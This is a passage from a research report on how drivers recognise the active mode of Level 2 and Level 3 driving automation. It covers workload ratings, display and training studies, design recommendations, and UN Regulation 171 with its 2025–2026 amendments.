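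Side tasks may explain part of that. Vasta and Biondi divided the studies of workload ratings by whether drivers also performed a side task. When drivers had a side task in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, with an average difference of 0.578 (95% interval 0.308 to 0.847). Without a side task, the difference was 0.059 (−0.262 to 0.381). Automation may therefore make driving feel less demanding mainly when the driver has something else to do. In the 2014 review, drivers whose cars steered and controlled their speed completed 261% as many tasks on a screen as manual drivers did. Using the automation this way is unsafe at Level 2, where the driver still has to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi's result for side tasks also rests on only five studies, and Banks and Stanton's drivers found the automation harder even though they had extra tasks.

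### How much of the increase is frustration

The ratings rose most where the automation caused trouble, which suggests that frustration contributed to the increase. But frustration cannot explain the whole increase in Banks and Stanton's study, because mental demand, time pressure and effort also rose. If the TLX total was the plain mean of the six scales, frustration alone would have had to rise by 90 points out of 100 to produce the 15-point rise in the total.

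Figalová and colleagues published the average for each scale, which makes a closer look possible. These are in the questionnaire's own units, normally 20 from one end of a scale to the other:

| Scale | Manual | Level 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 6.77 | 7.40 | +0.63 |
| Physical demand | 6.33 | 4.93 | −1.40 |
| Time pressure | 4.27 | 4.37 | +0.10 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 4.20 | 5.47 | +1.27 |
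| Effort | 6.27 | 6.50 | +0.23 |
| Frustration | 4.70 | 6.67 | +1.97 |
| Mean of all six | 5.42 | 5.89 | +0.47 |

Frustration rose more than any other rating. The mean of the other five rose by only 0.17 units, so frustration accounted for about 70% of the small increase in the total. Although the totals were similar, Level 2 driving was rated as less physically demanding but more frustrating than manual driving. However, none of the changes between manual and Level 2 driving was significant on its own, and the rise in frustration had a p-value of 0.13.

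Drivers were significantly more frustrated in Level 2 than in Level 3 (6.67 against 3.93), although the car drove the same way in both apart from the staged drift. Either the drift or the duty to supervise could explain the difference. The six people who missed the drift may have been especially puzzled, because they felt the safety driver correct the steering but received no explanation.

Among the Tesla owners, frustration fell along with the other five ratings, and the automation's effect on frustration differed significantly between owners and newcomers. Automation may therefore frustrate drivers mainly when it is new to them or makes mistakes.

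Frustration is one of the six ratings in the workload total. To separate it from that total, researchers could check whether the drivers whose frustration rose most also had the largest rise in the other five ratings, or slowed most in their responses. Stapel and colleagues collected the data for both comparisons, and Figalová and colleagues collected the data for the first. However, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be significant with 30 drivers, and about 0.53 with the 14 who completed the Dutch response task.

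## Displays, training and rules that help drivers know the mode

Some drivers mistake the mode because they miss a change or move the wrong control. Others never learned the rules or expected too much of the car from the start. Displays, controls, training and regulation each address some of these causes, but most of them also take up the attention of a driver who is already watching both the traffic and the automation.

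### Warning the driver before the assistance stops

Displays mainly help drivers who would otherwise miss a transition. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays in a simulator near Paris, with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65. The drivers had all used cruise control and had a positive attitude to automation, and they read a tutorial on the system's limits before driving. Renault took part in the research.

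Each driver came once a week for three weeks. The first and last drives lasted 30 minutes and contained 20 events: bends, traffic jams, missing lane markings and fog. Four of these events made some of the assistance stop. In a sharp bend or where the markings were missing, lane centring stopped and later resumed by itself while ACC continued, much as in the Volvo described earlier.

One group had a basic display that showed only which functions were active. The other group had an extended version with several additions:

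- a cloud symbol that turned yellow as the system approached a limit and red when it was about to reach one
- a message giving the cause and what the driver should do
- two descending notes when only lane centring stopped, and three when ACC stopped as well
- a steering wheel that felt stiffer while lane centring was on and jerked three times when it stopped.

| Measure | Basic display | Extended display |
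|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the instruments before the markings ran out | 5% | 13% |
| Average distance from the lane centre after fog stopped the assistance | 0.43 m | 0.29 m |
| Knowing that the system cannot handle every bend (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Knowing that ACC cannot brake for every slow vehicle (0 to 10) | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Rated workload, converted to a scale of 0 to 100 | 27 | 36 |

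(The paper's text swaps the two fog distances, but its table and its conclusion agree on which group steered better.)

The extended display helped most in fog. Drivers who had it steered better from the first session, although they neither looked at the instruments more nor knew more about how fog affects the system. Monsaingeon and colleagues think these drivers noticed the cloud out of the corner of their eye. The notes and the jerks in the wheel could equally explain the result, because the study tested all the additions together.

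In sharp bends and where lane markings were missing, the extended display made no significant difference to steering. Drivers who used it also did not learn which function had stopped, even though it had different sounds for losing one function and losing both. Both groups scored between about 4 and 6 out of 10 when asked whether ACC stops in a sharp bend. Only two of the 12 knowledge questions showed a significant difference between the displays, each with a p-value of about 0.03. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 significant differences across 12 questions, so it is uncertain whether the extended display improved drivers' knowledge.

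The effect on attention is clearer. Before a sharp bend, drivers with the extended display spent about five times as large a share of their time looking at the instruments. Monsaingeon and colleagues consider this appropriate because it shows that drivers were checking the state of the car. The UNECE regulation is stricter and does not count the instrument panel as an area relevant to driving when a car's monitoring system assesses whether the driver is looking away.

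The extended display also raised rated workload by 9 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings in both groups fell by about 8 points between the first drive and the last, but the gap between the groups did not narrow significantly. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that some extra work may be useful if it protects drivers from underload. In their simulator, the assistance stopped about eight times as often as in the hands-on cars in AAA's Los Angeles road test. On an ordinary motorway, the messages would probably add less work, but drivers would get less practice reading them.

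### Reading the display with and without a briefing

A warning is useful only if the driver understands it. *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) describes a study at IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. Half saw a simple instrument layout and half a complex one. Half of the participants received a short briefing on the icons beforehand. After each video, participants answered questions about what ACC and lane centring had been doing.

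According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), most people who did not get the briefing struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive, while many who did get it answered correctly. Even the briefed group often could not explain why the function had stopped. Almost everyone could tell when ACC had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle, but most people in both groups had trouble when the vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect.

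The briefing made the lane-centring display easier to use, but the choice of layout did not. People did better when they relied on the right icons, so part of the problem was not knowing where to look. Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps drivers notice signals that may require action, but not signals that show a continuing state.

These results probably show drivers at their best, because the participants did not have to drive and soon knew that questions about the display would follow each video. A driver in traffic has to notice the grey symbol without anyone asking about it.

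Drivers can hear a sound while looking at the road, although those in Wilson and colleagues' highway study missed the sound that marked a deactivation. In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kim (2024) argues that designers have used sound mainly to attract attention, which works but irritates people. In Kim's simulator experiments at Levels 2 and 3, informing drivers about what the automation was doing increased their trust and acceptance. Sound was particularly effective for information about the car's manoeuvres. Kim also designed spatial sounds to convey these manoeuvres, and a soundscape to replace the usual beep for takeover requests.

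Such sounds might have reassured the Mercedes driver whose car sped up behind a lorry. But drivers can trust and accept a system without knowing which mode it is in. In the French simulator, trust rose more with the extended display, but steering improved only in fog, so a display can make drivers more confident without making them much better at taking over.

### Seven recommendations from three incidents

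Revell and colleagues drew seven design recommendations from the three Mercedes incidents described earlier, covering the car's controls, behaviour and display.

| Recommendation | What it means | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Design for conflicting intentions | The car adapts or suspends its assistance when the driver starts a manual manoeuvre | The car and the driver pursue different goals |
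| Design for reassurance | The car announces an unusual action and the reason for it, for example on a head-up display | The driver mistakes normal behaviour for a fault |
| Design for appropriate mental models | The driver can understand each function, and it does not clash with what they already know | The driver expects ACC to work like ordinary cruise control |
| Design for context | The car follows a lorry differently from a car, or prepares the driver for the fact that it does not | The driver's expectations depend on the traffic |
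| Design for varied people and conditions | The display does not rely on small symbols or on colour alone | Sunlight or poor eyesight hides the mode |
| Make the mode prominent | Drivers can easily detect and interpret the mode and any change in it | The driver misses or misreads a transition |
| Make different controls distinct | Controls differ in shape, position or method of use | The driver's hand finds the wrong stalk |

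Revell and colleagues did not build or test any of these designs. Some of the recommendations may conflict. A car that followed less closely whenever the driver signalled would suit a driver waiting to overtake, but it would add one more rule to learn. Volvo, Hyundai and Tesla cars already each respond differently to the indicator.

Distinctly shaped controls probably require the least attention from drivers, who can tell them apart by touch while watching the road. Aircraft designers adopted distinct shapes after the B-17 crashes. The cost falls mainly on the manufacturer, and Revell and colleagues point out that carmakers often have good engineering and financial reasons for adding new functions to existing controls. But distinct stalks would not prevent every accidental change, because drivers in Gothenburg and Warwickshire also switched the assistance off with the pedals or the steering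 wheel.

### Simpler transitions and stated reasons

A car could return to manual control whenever its assistance stops, whether because of lost lane markings, a tap on the brake or a request to take over. The driver would then need to remember one rule instead of several. The Gothenburg drivers who wrongly expected Level 2 after Level 3 seemed to learn the actual rule from one experience, so a consistent rule may be easy to pick up. However, it would not match everyone's first guess, since Kim found that drivers have no dominant expectation of which mode follows some interventions.

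If the system switches everything off at once, however, a driver who misses the change loses more help. When the lane markings disappear, the car may drift, but if ACC stays on it still slows for the vehicle ahead. If everything switches off, the driver has to brake as well as steer. Removing a mode also does not guarantee understanding, since many drivers of fka's simplified system believed it had an ACC mode when it did not. A single fallback mode therefore makes most sense with a signal that is hard to miss.

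Drivers also learn to restart the assistance without learning why it stopped. A display can address this by giving a reason for each switch-off, as the extended display in the French simulator did. Drivers learned more about bends, where the information was available for 20 seconds, than about fog or missing markings, where it was available for 3 seconds. Monsaingeon and colleagues think 3 seconds may have been too short to read it.

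A driver who has just lost steering assistance should not be reading. A short sound or vibration could signal the change, and the car could keep the written reason available until the next stop. None of these studies tested that combination, but it would alert the driver immediately and let them learn from the explanation later.

### Training that drivers will use

Training addresses gaps in a driver's lasting knowledge of the system. The IIHS experiment shows that even a short briefing can help people recognize when lane centring is off. But the test came soon after the briefing, so it does not show whether the benefit lasted. Participants also answered questions about videos, so the experiment did not measure mode errors while driving.

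The French study followed drivers for longer. Where the markings were missing, their average distance from the centre of the lane fell from 1.42 m in the first drive to 1.07 m in the last, whichever display they had. Between those drives, they practised each type of event in a separate drive. Even 1.07 m is poor, because it would put a car 1.8 m wide over the edge of the 3.5 m lane used in the earlier example. The researchers measured steering and knowledge, but they did not ask drivers during the drive which mode they thought was active, and they did not test them again after the third week.

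Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, studied whether drivers would use training voluntarily. In focus groups, owners of Level 2 cars said they had learned mainly by trial and error. They wanted training they could do at their own pace, and they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff, the kind of orientation IIHS had suggested.

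The researchers then asked people to drive a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E on a 107-mile route. They told the drivers that the car was a prototype under study, but didn't tell anyone to use the training materials. Half the drivers could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points along the route. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

More than 80% of the drivers offered the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and drivers were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the flip-book. Interactive training is therefore a promising way to reach people who ignore the manual. Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether the training improved understanding or prevented mistakes.

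Training during a drive also takes some of the driver's attention away from the road. The researchers chose a route where they expected light traffic, and started the messages only in places they considered safe, such as straight sections without merging vehicles. A commercial version would have to identify such moments automatically on any road. Training in a parked car avoids this distraction, but fewer people in this study reported using it.

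### Can a display correct a wrong expectation?

Better displays may do little for drivers who formed the wrong idea of a system before they got into the car, an objection that follows from Novakazi's model. An IIHS survey shows how early such ideas can start. IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of Level 2 systems without telling them who made the systems or what the systems did.

When the name was "Autopilot", 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four names, 33% or fewer thought so, even for Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go. A driver who thinks it is safe to let go with Autopilot may misunderstand their role even when the display shows the right mode. They may see a green steering symbol, correctly conclude that the car is steering, and take their hands off the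 wheel.

The French results give the objection some support. Drivers were told about ACC's braking limits in a tutorial and experienced them during six drives, but they still knew little about them. Their average scores were below 4 out of 10 with both displays.

A display can still help drivers without changing their beliefs. In fog, drivers with the extended display steered better although they knew no more about the system. This fits the counter cycle, in which a signal leads directly to an action. A display can also show the driver's role. In the survey of Level 2 users described earlier, more people knew they had to hold the wheel when the display showed this with an icon and a written instruction.

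Carmakers can also change the car to fit what drivers expect. Most owners already assume that their car leaves lane centring on during small steering corrections, so a car that works this way does not require them to correct that assumption. According to IIHS, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Owners were not randomly assigned a design, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

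The objection is therefore weaker for missed transitions than for role confusion, because a driver can respond to a good signal without understanding the system well.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Regulation works on the manufacturer's choices. UNECE's Regulation No 171, which entered into force on 22 September 2024, requires manufacturers to "implement strategies to ensure mode awareness". Its more specific requirements in the original text are:

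| Situation | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | Inform the driver whether the system or function is active or, where applicable, in standby |
| It detects that it is approaching a limit | Inform the driver with "appropriate lead time" |
| It detects that it has passed a limit | Go into standby and notify the driver immediately |
| One function fails | Show visually which functions remain or are missing |
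| The whole system fails | Switch off and give at least a visual warning |
| The driver tries to switch on a failed function | Give notice of the fault and that the function is unavailable |
| The driver switches the system off | Not move automatically to another system that continuously controls speed or steering |

Messages must be clear and timely, and must encourage the driver to understand the system's state and their own tasks. The driver must also be able to distinguish the system's status from that of any higher-level automation in the same car. Manufacturers must prevent the system from switching rapidly between standby and active mode, which would give the driver a stream of changes to follow.

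The regulation leaves most of the design open. It does not specify the colour, size or position of the mode symbol, or how many seconds of advance notice the system must give. Messages may use sight, sound, touch or a suitable combination of these. A silent change of symbol could therefore satisfy the rule for an ordinary switch to standby, if the approval authority accepts it as clear and timely. The system generally does not have to explain why it reached a limit.

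The rule on switching off partly supports the idea that the system should always return to the same mode. Under this rule, ACC should not keep running after a driver deliberately switches the whole system off. The rule does not specify what happens after a tap on the brake or the loss of lane markings, and current cars differ in these cases.

The regulation's requirements for controls are close to Revell and colleagues' recommendation. Controls dedicated to the system must be clearly distinguishable, for example by size, shape, colour or spacing, but a control may have several functions. Manufacturers must also provide free, non-technical information about the modes and the transitions between them, and must not mislead customers about the system's limits. According to the regulation's introduction, regulators cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand this material, and a uniform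 standard for displays, modes and methods of overriding is needed so that drivers can switch safely between makes.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

UNECE has since extended the regulation twice. A first series of amendments entered into force on 26 September 2025, according to the Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). The responsible UN committee adopted a second series in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The proposal for this second series covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from highways, periods without requests to hold the wheel, and stronger driver monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *UN R171* (2026).

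These changes may make the mode more important to know and harder to recognize. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative at a UN meeting in January 2026 welcomed the better monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 systems too close to fully automated ones. The report also records a statement by the chair of the group drafting the amendments that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects in the earlier versions.

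Smaller changes to the original text were due for a vote in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they include revisions to the paragraphs on system limits, the system being off by default, and what the driver must be told.

China is developing its own national standard on the same subject. At the January meeting, its representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the UN regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before adding to them. The chair replied by inviting all delegations to submit safety data.

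The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which UNECE issues these regulations, so Regulation 171 does not bind carmakers there. IIHS has instead urged manufacturers to find better ways of alerting drivers if people do not understand when the assistance has lapsed.

Europe also has a voluntary incentive in Euro NCAP, the consumer safety-testing programme, which began grading assisted driving in 2020. Its original scheme counted the display of system status towards a driver engagement score, and a low score limited the credit a car could earn for capable automation.
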